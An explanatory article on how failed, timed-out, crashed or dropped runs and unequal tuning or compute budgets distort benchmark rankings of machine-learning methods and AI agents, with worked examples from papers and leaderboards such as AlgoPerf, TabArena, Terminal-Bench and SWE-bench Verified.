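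Pawel and colleagues reply that the score now belongs to a mixture of two methods. When they tried the procedure on the data from Carter and colleagues, with random-effects meta-analysis as the fallback, the false-positive rate of p-curve fell from about 6% to about 2%. Since p-curve worked in only 23% of the repetitions, it contributed 0.23 × 6%, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the fallback supplied the rest. The 2% fairly describes what happens to a researcher who follows the procedure, but it is a poor measure of p-curve itself. A method that fails often can also look worse than a competitor because its fallback is weak, even if it performs better wherever both methods work.

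Wünsch and colleagues concede that a fallback score does not describe the method alone, but they argue that a method that sometimes fails has no score of its own over all the data sets. This is convincing for a study that advises users. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether a method is worth repairing, who needs separate figures for its failure rate and its scores where it works.

The choice of fallback also gives researchers some room to favour a method. In the example with three methods, method 1 scores 0.8325 with method 2 as its fallback, but 0.8375 with method 3, which ties it with method 2 for first place. Wünsch and colleagues therefore advise researchers to limit the number of fallbacks, plan them in advance where possible and report every combination they try. They suggest that researchers without time to investigate each failure at least report the results under both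 deletion rules and the failure rate of each method.

### Ranking without filling in scores

Himmi and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the order of the systems on each task. For each task, the rule averages each system's rank over all the complete orderings that agree with the recorded scores. On data set 3 in the example, method 3 beat method 2 and method 1 has no score, so three orderings are possible: 1-3-2, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. The average rank is 1.33 for method 3, 2 for method 1 and 2.67 for method 2. The rule then adds up each system's average ranks over all the tasks, a voting procedure called the Borda count. The lowest total wins, so method 2 comes first with 7.33, against 8.33 for each of the others.

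Listing every ordering would take far too long with many systems, but the averages have a simple form. If *k* of *N* systems have scores on a task, then

- the system in place *r* among those *k* gets the rank *r* × (*N* + 1) / (*k* + 1)
- a system without a score gets the rank (*N* + 1) / 2

The second value is the middle of the table, so the rule assumes that a missing system would, on average, have finished in the middle. That is reasonable if the reason for the gap is unrelated to performance, but the rule overrates systems that are missing where they are weak.

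Himmi and colleagues give an example with ten language systems on four tasks from the XTREME benchmark, after removing 18 of the 40 scores. System M0 came first on all three tasks for which it still had a score. System M7's only score was 92.6 on sentence retrieval, where it came third of six systems. Averaging the available scores puts M7 first and M0 third, because every system scored high on sentence retrieval. The ranking rule puts M0 first and M7 fifth, which is more sensible. But it also puts M5, which had no scores at all, sixth, ahead of M4, M8 and M9.

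Himmi and colleagues tested their rule by removing scores at random from four benchmarks and measuring how far the ranking moved from the one based on all the scores. Their rule was more stable than averaging the available scores, especially with 5% to 40% of the scores missing. The two approaches agreed on the winner in 52% of trials on one benchmark and in only 10% to 20% on the other three. The rule's assumption holds when scores are removed at random, so the tests don't show how it performs when crashes remove mainly low scores.

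The proposal includes a margin of error for the share of contests in which one system beats another:

margin = √(−ln *δ* / (2*z*)),

where *z* is the number of times the two systems have met and *δ* is the accepted chance of error. With *δ* = 0.1 and 500 contests, the margin is about 0.05. With four contests it is 0.54, so even a system that won all four would not be reliably better. The margin covers chance variation only, and a biased pattern of gaps can make the estimate wrong by more than that.

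### How the rule compares with other choices

Researchers also choose the data sets, the metric and the way of combining scores, and these choices may matter more than the rule for gaps. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured this on an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. The comparison used 18 data sets. Nießl and colleagues varied four choices:

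- nine selections of data sets: all 18, or roughly half of them chosen by a property such as the number of patients
- two performance metrics
- four rules for filling gaps
- four ways of combining results across data sets, such as the mean or the median

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 analyses of the same experiment, each with its own ranking. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second at best. The remaining method, which ignores everything known about the patient, came third at best. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

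A researcher could find a flattering analysis without searching all 288. Nießl and colleagues also changed one choice at a time, keeping whichever option most helped a given method. This gave eight of the 13 methods their best rank from any of the 288 analyses, and 11 needed no more than two changes.

The rules for filling gaps differed in how they treated a method that failed on some of the repeated runs on a data set. One of the metrics was an error score on which 0 is perfect and 0.25 is as good as guessing. The original study gave a method the mean of its completed runs if it failed on up to 20% of them, and 0.25 if it failed on more. A method with a mean error of 0.15 would therefore receive 0.15 after failing on 19% of its runs and 0.25 after failing on 21%. Nießl and colleagues tried a smoother formula. With *r* as the share of failed runs, and for a method that does better than guessing,

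substitute = 0.25 − (0.25 − mean of completed runs) × (1 − *r*).

The same method would then receive 0.169 and 0.171. The other two rules used the mean or the guessing score in all cases.

Of the four choices, the rule for gaps had the least effect on the rankings, while the metric and the selection of data sets had the most. When both were fixed, changing the rule for gaps often made little difference, and sometimes none.

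Gaps can still be harmful. A rule for filling them can move an average only in proportion to the share of scores missing, so its effect in one study is weak evidence of its effect in a study with more failures. The four rules also didn't include complete-case deletion, which changes which data sets count, and the choice of data sets was one of the two choices with the largest effect. Nießl and colleagues warn against generalizing from their example, in which many of the methods performed about equally well and small changes could easily reorder them.

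### Current practice in tabular benchmarks

Comparisons of methods for tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets, now use several of these rules side by side. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 data sets and set up a public leaderboard. They ran each model only within its stated limits, to represent it fairly, so two models could not cover the whole benchmark. TabPFN v2 accepts at most 10,000 training examples, 500 columns and ten classes, and TabICL handles only classification, with at most 100,000 examples and 500 columns. Wünsch and colleagues would agree that a method should not be penalized on data outside the limits its developers set.

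The paper's main chart leaves out both models, and a separate chart compares them with the others on the data sets they can handle. The live leaderboard includes them on all 51 data sets, using imputed results. The separate chart is the better guide to which model is best on small tables. The leaderboard gives a rough idea of how well someone would do by using a model wherever it can run and a substitute on large tables.

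According to *Chunked TabPFN* (Sergazinov and Yin, 2025), the substitute was a random forest with default settings. TabPFN v2's memory use grows with the square of the number of training examples, which makes it hard to run on large tables. Sergazinov and Yin avoided this problem by processing the data in blocks, which gives the same result apart from rounding. They then replaced the imputed scores with real ones to check the substitute's effect.

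TabArena reports results as Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. The default random forest has a rating of 1000 by definition. TabPFN v2 with default settings had a rating of 1227 with the imputed scores, and Sergazinov and Yin obtained 1254 with real ones. A 27-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of contests, and the confidence intervals overlap. None of the ten other entries in their main table falls between the two ratings, so the model would not have overtaken any of them. Imputing the random forest's scores lowered TabPFN v2's rating only slightly, and a reduction is expected when most of the models beat that baseline.

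*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, uses a harsher substitute. It ranks models on 274 data sets from another benchmark, TALENT, and fills the cells where a model failed with K-nearest-neighbour values, apparently the scores of a simple method that predicts from the most similar known examples. Sergazinov and Yin list that method with a rating of 475 on TabArena, so it would beat the default random forest there only about once in 20 contests. The same failure can therefore hurt a model's results much more on TALENT than on TabArena.

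Prior Labs discloses these substitutions in the chart, where a label next to each affected model's name gives the number of imputed results and their percentage of the model's cells. For a set of 100 forecasting tasks, the report instead has a table with a column of failure counts, which lists 11 for a combination of statistical models, two for an older version of TabPFN and none for the other ten models.

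Readers can use the percentage of a model's scores that are imputed to work out how much the substitutes could matter. In a ranking of 21 models, a substitute score can put a model's rank on one data set off by at most 20 places. If 5% of the model's scores are imputed, its average rank can be off by at most 0.05 × 20 = 1 place. A model two places behind a competitor with no gaps would therefore still be behind if every missing score had been the best on its data set.

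## How compute budgets decide which results exist

Researchers with a limited compute budget must decide how long each run can last, how many settings to try for each method, how many seeds to use and which models to test in full. These decisions determine which scores exist, and they can change which method scores higher even if no run crashes.

### Time limits and censored running times

Suppose two programs each attempt 100 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. Program A solves 90 problems in 10 seconds each and times out on the other 10. Program B solves all 100 in 15 seconds each. If researchers average only the solved problems, A looks faster, with an average of 10 seconds compared with 15 for B.

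A timeout is more informative than an ordinary empty cell, because it shows that the true running time exceeds the limit. Statisticians call such a value right-censored. Even if A had been about to solve all ten remaining problems when time ran out, its average would be

(90 × 10 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 19 seconds,

so B is certainly faster on average.

The usual remedy counts each timeout as a multiple of the limit. *ParamILS* (2014), which presents a method for tuning solvers automatically, calls the result the penalized average runtime, or PAR. With a limit of *T* seconds and a multiple of *k*,

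PAR*k* = (total time on solved problems + *k* × *T* × number of timeouts) / number of problems.

PAR10 counts a timeout as ten times the time limit. It is the most common measure in research on choosing the best solver for each problem, according to *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020). Under PAR10, A scores (900 + 10 × 1,000) / 100 = 109 and B scores 15.

The factor of ten is a convention, not an estimate of how long the unsolved problems would have taken, and the choice of factor can determine whether A or B ranks first. If A needed only 2 seconds for each problem it solved, it would beat B under PAR1 (11.8 against 15) and lose under PAR2 (21.8 against 15). Which is actually faster would depend on whether A needed more than 132 seconds on average for the ten problems it left unsolved. The penalty also grows with the time limit. If the researchers allowed 200 seconds and the original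 A still solved only 90 problems, its PAR10 would rise from 109 to 209.

According to *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021), dropping timed-out runs underestimates running times, as does counting each timeout as the limit itself. *Run2Survive* (2020) avoids choosing a substitute running time by using survival analysis, a family of statistical methods that treat a timeout as a run known only to last longer than the limit.

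Published results can show the same reversal as the invented example. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three ways of inferring a system's rules from its behaviour, on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds. It reports the number of problems solved and three PAR scores, from which readers can calculate the average time on solved problems.

| Approach | Problems solved | Average on solved problems | PAR1 | PAR2 | PAR10 |
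|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 213 | 23.3 s | 54.4 s | 88.2 s | 358.2 s |
| TCT | 175 | 20.8 s | 96.4 s | 177.7 s | 827.7 s |
| TOT | 89 | 19.6 s | 196.0 s | 384.8 s | 1,894.8 s |

CL is the best approach under every penalty but the slowest if the timeouts are left out. TOT has the lowest average time on solved problems because it solved only 89.

A median runtime can hide timeouts because it doesn't depend on how long the slowest problems take. In early experiments for *ParamILS*, tuning a solver for the lowest median runtime produced settings that timed out on a large share of the problems, though fewer than half.

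### Training runs that never reach the target

AlgoPerf is a benchmark for training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights. Each submission trains the same networks on the same hardware, and its result on each training task, or workload, is the time it takes to reach a target score. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first competition, which had 18 submissions.

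A run that doesn't reach the target within its time budget receives an infinite time. Runs that hit an error before their first evaluation, such as running out of memory, have a separate label. In the division that allowed submissions to try five settings per workload, 33 of the 154 results (21%) were infinite because the submission missed the target, and 5 (3%) were errors. In the division without outside tuning, 31 of the 84 results (37%) were infinite for the same reason, and 4 (5%) were errors.

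An average that includes an infinite time is itself infinite, so AlgoPerf uses performance profiles. A profile shows the share of workloads on which a submission reached the target within *τ* times the fastest submission's time. The score is the area under this curve from *τ* = 1 to *τ* = 4, scaled to a maximum of 1. If a submission took *r* times as long as the fastest one, the workload therefore earns it

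(4 − *r*) / 3 if *r* is below 4, and 0 otherwise,

and its score is the mean over all workloads. Taking twice as long as the fastest submission earns 0.67. Missing the target earns nothing, the same as taking four times as long.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also calculated average speed-ups, replacing each infinite time with the full time budget, much as PAR1 does. The submission CASPR Adaptive came third on this measure although it had a finite time on only four of the eight main workloads. The researchers consider speed-ups less meaningful than the benchmark score because the penalty for missing a target is so weak.

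The benchmark score has the opposite weakness, since a near miss scores no better than a complete failure. On one image recognition workload, only one submission in the division with tuning reached the target reliably. Three others, including the baseline, reached it in at least one of five repetitions and fell just short in the rest, but they received no finite score because that required three successes.

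Such near misses can change a ranking substantially. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 submissions from a later round on nine workloads, then recalculated the ranking with easier targets. Relaxing every target by 12% moved a version of the algorithm Muon from sixth place to first. The relaxed ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because the same relaxation can save much more time on one workload than on another. With targets 10% easier, a baseline needed about 5% of its original time on one workload but about 75% on another.

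Another ranking of the submissions used training steps instead of time, to distinguish those that made more progress per step from those that ran each step faster. A submission that had run out of time still had its step count set to infinity, because nobody knew how many more steps it would have needed.

### Unequal tuning

Most training methods have settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Researchers try several combinations and report the best result. A method that gets more trials has more chances to produce a good result, so researchers can make their own method look better by tuning it more than the methods they compare it with.

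Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the score that a researcher should expect from the best of *n* trials. If the trials use randomly chosen settings and *V* is the score of one trial, then

expected best of *n* = Σ *v* × [Pr(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − Pr(*V* < *v*)^*n*],

where the sum runs over the possible scores *v*. The best of *n* trials is at most *v* only if all *n* are, which has probability Pr(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n*. Subtracting the chance that all *n* trials score below *v* leaves the chance that the best is exactly *v*.

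For example, suppose method A scores 78 or 82 with equal probability. Method B is harder to tune and scores 70 with probability 0.8 and 86 with probability 0.2. The expected best score after *n* independent trials is 82 − 4 × 0.5^*n* for A and 86 − 16 × 0.8^*n* for B.

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| 10 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| 20 | 82.0 | 85.8 |

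A is better with up to six trials and B with seven or more. If B's inventors give it 20 trials and A five, B leads by 3.9 points. If A's inventors do the reverse, A leads by 1.2 points. (The same arithmetic benefits a developer who tests many private variants and submits the best to a leaderboard.)

Dodge and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more. But each trial of the network took more computing, at 39 seconds on a GPU compared with 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. The two methods also had different ranges of settings to search, so Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes such a comparison fair.

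Most papers in 2018 did not give readers enough information to check for unequal tuning. In a random sample of 50 experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported how many tuning trials the researchers had run.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimate is biased when it is based on a small number of trials, and tends to be too low. With two recorded scores, 70 and 90, the formula gives an expected best of two trials of 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 90 = 85 rather than 90, because it allows for drawing the same trial twice. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative, but an estimator with a small, steady bias can be more useful than an unbiased one that varies widely. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared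 three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, and the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

The size of the tuning budget still matters for newer methods. In the 2026 AlgoPerf study, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four training algorithms. DiLoCo had the best expected result with up to five trials, because only 1% of its settings performed very poorly. NAdamW and Muon overtook it with larger budgets, although about 70% of their settings did.

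Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, attribute part of the reported speedup from new language model training algorithms to unequal tuning. Many papers had reported that these algorithms were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned ten algorithms carefully and found that the advantage of the best type fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. They also blame limited test setups, such as comparing algorithms before training has finished.

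### Dropped seeds and diverged runs

Researchers can also run the same settings with several seeds and leave out the worst runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) criticized this practice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It noted that papers often reported only the top few of several runs, or averaged the results of fewer than five.

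"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with only the random seed changed between runs. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to make such a split, so this one result shows that a difference like this can occur but does not show that it is common.

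If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds in reinforcement learning for language models. With that much variation, reporting only the best five of ten runs would add about 3.7 points to the average score.

Many published improvements are smaller than that. For a standard deviation of *σ* and a true difference of *Δ*, the number of seeds each method needs is

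*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *Δ*²,

if researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With *σ* = 5 points, *What Broke & Why* puts the requirement at 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, estimates that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task.

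Using only a few seeds can also give false confidence. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, compared results from three and 20 seeds. On two tasks the margin of error was wider with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

Small samples are especially unreliable when runs either succeed or fail completely. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) tests an algorithm on driving an underpowered car up a hill, where a run scores about −130 if it succeeds and exactly −200 if it fails. Eight of ten runs succeeded, and all ten averaged −144.9. An earlier set of three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6. With a failure rate of 20%, at least two of three runs would fail about one time in ten. Averaging only the eight successes from the larger set would give about −131, with no indication of how often the algorithm fails.

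Language model training has a similar problem. The loss, a measure of prediction error, sometimes shoots up during training and does not recover. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differ only in their seed, two of which diverged in this way. Reporting only the other two would make the setup look stable. The researchers instead repeated each experiment with 20 seeds and reported the percentage of runs that diverged. They counted a run as diverged when its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They stopped some runs after 20,000 steps because they lacked computing power, so they could not observe any later divergence.

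Most teams can afford only one full training run of a large model. When the loss spikes, they may return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training since then. If the published loss curve shows only the training they kept, readers can't see the spikes or the restarts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, also counts the spikes in discarded training and reports how much training was lost.

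Teams can make runs harder to drop by listing them in advance. For one study, *StructRL* (2026) carried out 38 planned runs in 90-minute windows, resumed the unfinished ones in the next window, and reported all 38.

### Which runs enter a scaling law

Full-size training runs are so expensive that developers train smaller models and extrapolate. A scaling law is a formula fitted to these smaller runs that predicts performance from the resources used. A common form is

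loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. The fitted law can then recommend how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Their tables record whether each paper fitted its law to all the data or a subset:

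- 22 papers did not specify this.
- 16 used no subset.
- 5 described what they had excluded or selected.
- For the other 8, the question did not apply or the entry is blank.

Readers of about half of the 43 papers with a relevant entry can't tell which results were used in the fit. The exclusions include early checkpoints (saved versions of a partly trained model), small models and outliers. The survey has no separate count of diverged or crashed runs, so it doesn't show how often researchers dropped them.

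Li and colleagues also tested how much the selection of models matters. They fitted the formula to their own models, which ranged from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and then removed those above about 100 million. The recommended ratio of data to parameters changed greatly. This is worrying for teams on small budgets, which have to give up the largest models first. When Li and colleagues kept only models with at most 18 units of data per parameter, the recommended ratios for very large budgets were below 18. When they kept only models with at least 22, the recommended ratios were above 22.

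Some papers state exactly which runs they exclude. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) removes unfinished runs, unstable runs, and runs whose final loss is either above 4 or over 0.3 higher than the best loss for the same model and data size. Readers can judge these rules, but the rules select runs partly by their results. A law fitted to the remaining runs predicts how well a setup performs if training goes well, and can't identify settings that are likely to fail.

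The same applies to measures of fit. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports that its scaling law explains 94% of the variation in loss after excluding failed runs, and it describes plans to repeat those runs with new seeds. The fit covers only three data sizes, so restoring even one run could change the fit noticeably.

### Agents that cost too much to test in full

AI agents can be expensive even to test, because each task takes many steps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates that a full test costs about $285 for the model Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 for GPT-6-astra, which has the highest pass rate. Tasks that a model never solves account for between 83% and 99% of its cost, depending on the model. GPT-6-astra costs an average of $664 on an unsolved task and $101 on a solved one.

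A team that abandons tasks when the bill gets too high will therefore mostly abandon tasks that the agent was going to fail. If it also removes them from the denominator, the reported success rate will be too high. Counting them as failures is closer to the truth but misses some tasks the agent would have solved later. Across the benchmark, stopping every agent after two hours would eliminate the third hour of work, which accounts for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solved tasks. Stopping only the most expensive model early would put it at a disadvantage.

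Testing on fewer tasks is another way to save money, but the share of tasks needed varies widely between benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) uses public results to find the smallest share that would usually lead to the same choice between agents as the full benchmark. When any difference between two agents counted, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of the comparisons unresolved.

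Teams can also run fewer attempts per task. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks with five attempts each, or 445 runs per agent. One attempt per task would use about a fifth of the compute. If the score is the average success rate, running fewer attempts makes the score noisier but does not bias it. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, fewer attempts lower the score. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt would solve a task 30% of the time with one attempt and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time with five.

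*SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate Salesforce's business software, found that every method tested solved more tasks when the spending limit per task was higher. A dollar buys fewer steps from an expensive model than from a cheap one, so comparing models at equal spending can produce a different winner than comparing them at equal steps.

Benchmarks increasingly publish what their tests cost, which helps readers see where a team was under pressure to save money. But readers can't tell from a cost table which runs the team skipped. The AutoML benchmark was more explicit and identified which four-hour results were incomplete because the budget had run out.

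### When a limit is part of the question

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, says that an infinite time budget would be ideal but that longer budgets make the benchmark more expensive. The first AlgoPerf competition used about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each.

Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) recommend shorter time limits for future rounds. In the division without outside tuning, the winner never needed more than a third of the allowed time on any workload it completed. Another submission, NAdamW Sequential, needed more than a third to reach the target on two workloads, so a limit of one third would have given it infinite times on both. A shorter limit can therefore lower the scores of slower methods without changing the winner.

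A limit causes no bias if the conclusion includes it, as when researchers compare what each method can produce within an hour. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build conversational agents for businesses, makes the limit part of the task. Each agent has a budget *b* for its average spending per conversation, *c*, and overspending reduces its score by

max(0, *c* / *b* − 1).

An agent that spends 20% too much loses 0.2. Without this penalty, a developer could simply use the most powerful model for everything.

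A declared limit also has to be enforced. *GateTruth* (2026), a chip design benchmark, stops agents that exceed their budget and scores what they have produced, so these runs stay in the results. But it checks the budget only between steps, so a single long step can take an agent well past the limit.

Comparisons between methods with unequal tuning budgets can still be valid. Dodge and colleagues (2019) point out that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the extra tuning or both.

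## Infrastructure errors in tests of AI agents

A question-and-answer test compares a model's reply with a stored answer, so little besides the reply affects the score. An agent test gives the model a task on a computer, such as repairing a program, and the computer can fail as well as the model. The model works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software and with limits on memory, processor time and often network access. A harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, runs the model's commands in the container and returns the output until the agent stops or runs out of time. Grading code then checks what the agent left behind.

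Many parts of an agent test can fail regardless of what the model does. The container may not start, a package may no longer be available online, or the model provider may reject a request. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed how agents fail on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They first had to set aside about 27% of the recorded attempts because of infrastructure errors.

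### How a memory limit ends a run

The documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, describes two memory settings in *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*. The request is the amount of memory that the system reserves for a container, and the limit is the amount above which the operating system may stop the container.

Suppose a task's author specifies 2 GB of memory, and the agent briefly needs 2.2 GB while it installs software. The system has reserved 2 GB on a machine with more to spare. If the limit is 6 GB, the container uses some of the spare memory and the run continues. If the limit is also 2 GB, the operating system can stop one of the container's processes. If that is the main process, the container shuts down and the run ends.

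The operating system doesn't always act immediately, so the same spike might end one run but not another. A container that reaches its processor limit, by contrast, slows down instead of stopping, and the agent may then run out of time.

### Anthropic's experiment with six resource settings

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described how container resource settings affect scores. The company's engineers had noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the public leaderboard, and that container errors were ending as many as 6% of tasks. Their cluster used each task's resource specification as both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, while the service behind the leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

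The engineers then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1x) to no cap. The main results came from three of these settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | no clear difference (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

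Up to 3x, the extra resources prevented crashes but did not detectably raise the score. Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise, so the rest must have come from agents solving tasks in ways that a tighter limit ruled out.

In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other agents implement the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use little memory to agents that make good use of resource-intensive tools.

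Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a hard limit of three times the specification. The engineers found the same pattern in other Anthropic models, though the size of the effect varied, but they had not rigorously tested models from other companies.

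They also varied memory on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, using 227 problems with ten attempts each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at 5x than at 1x. Those tasks need less memory, so one would expect a smaller effect.

### Whether to count a crashed run

Anthropic reports that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution when it hit the limit. Removing such runs from the denominator inflates the score. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and solves 600, and another 58 attempts (5.8%) crash, all of which would have failed. The true score is 60%, but without the crashed runs it becomes

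600 / 942 = 63.7%.

This is the bias from averaging only completed runs, with a mean of zero for the missing scores.

The scores alone don't show how many of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Scores varied by just under 2 points between 1x and 3x, while errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The variation may have been chance, but if it was a real gain from runs that no longer crashed, about half of those runs succeeded. If half of the 58 crashed runs in the example would have succeeded with more memory, the true score is 62.9%. Removing the crashed runs then overstates the score by 0.8 points, and counting them as failures understates it by 2.9 points.

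Repeating the run avoids this choice, if researchers decide beforehand which errors justify a repeat. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, the researchers replaced runs interrupted by faults in the model provider's service or their own machines. They needed 768 scored runs for eight agents, and interruptions spoiled another 345. They counted timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. When a task ended up with more than three valid runs, they kept the three most recent, regardless of score.

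*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining servers and networks, repeats a run if it fails before the attempt begins. It scores runs that fail later, so an agent can't get a second try by breaking its own environment. If the damage prevents the grading code from running, the attempt scores zero and appears separately in the report.

Even errors that occur before the agent starts can affect agents unequally. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), another command-line benchmark, some containers had old or unusual software on which the harness couldn't install agents from other developers. The harness's own agent, Terminus-2, needed no installation, so it was unaffected. By contrast, *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five Terminal-Bench tasks on which the grading code timed out for both agents compared. It keeps all five in the denominator, which lowers both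 scores but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Similar errors can also have different causes. *MANGO Arena* (2026) puts models in charge of companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 requests to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, and the simulation recorded each as an order of zero and a broken rule. Luna's requests failed because they exceeded the API provider's limit of 20 per minute, which has nothing to do with the model's ability. But in the second round, seven more DeepSeek requests failed because the model used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. A user would have the same problem, so there is a good case for counting those seven failures against the model.

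Automatically counting missing results as failures can also create a gap between agents where none exists. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined results on an airline customer-service test from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent trailed one built for the test by 13 points. The grading code ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways, and the general-purpose agent often ended conversations differently. As a result, only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% for the other agent, and the leaderboard stored ungraded conversations as failures.

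When Liu graded the saved conversations, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so not all of it reflects difficult work. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a notice, but the archived scores haven't changed. Liu suggests printing every score with the share of attempts that were graded.

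### Missing tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Some infrastructure errors lead evaluators to drop a task altogether. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers have checked. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests. Epoch AI uses 484. It excludes the other 16, which don't run reliably on its machines, typically because a test needs network access or the required software versions conflict.

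A score on some of the tasks limits what the score on all 500 could be. If a model solves a share *p* of *k* tasks, it has solved *p* × *k* of them. Its full score is lowest if it would have failed every missing task and highest if it would have solved them all:

lowest = *p* × *k* / 500

highest = (*p* × *k* + 500 − *k*) / 500.

The width of this range is (500 − *k*) / 500, whatever the model's score. It is 4.6 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Epoch AI's tests and 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

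Those 4.6 points mattered in August 2025. On August 5, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported that the model scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for the earlier o3, both on the same 477 tasks.

| Model | Reported score | Tasks scored | Lowest on 500 | Highest on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
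| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 477 | 65.9% | 70.5% |

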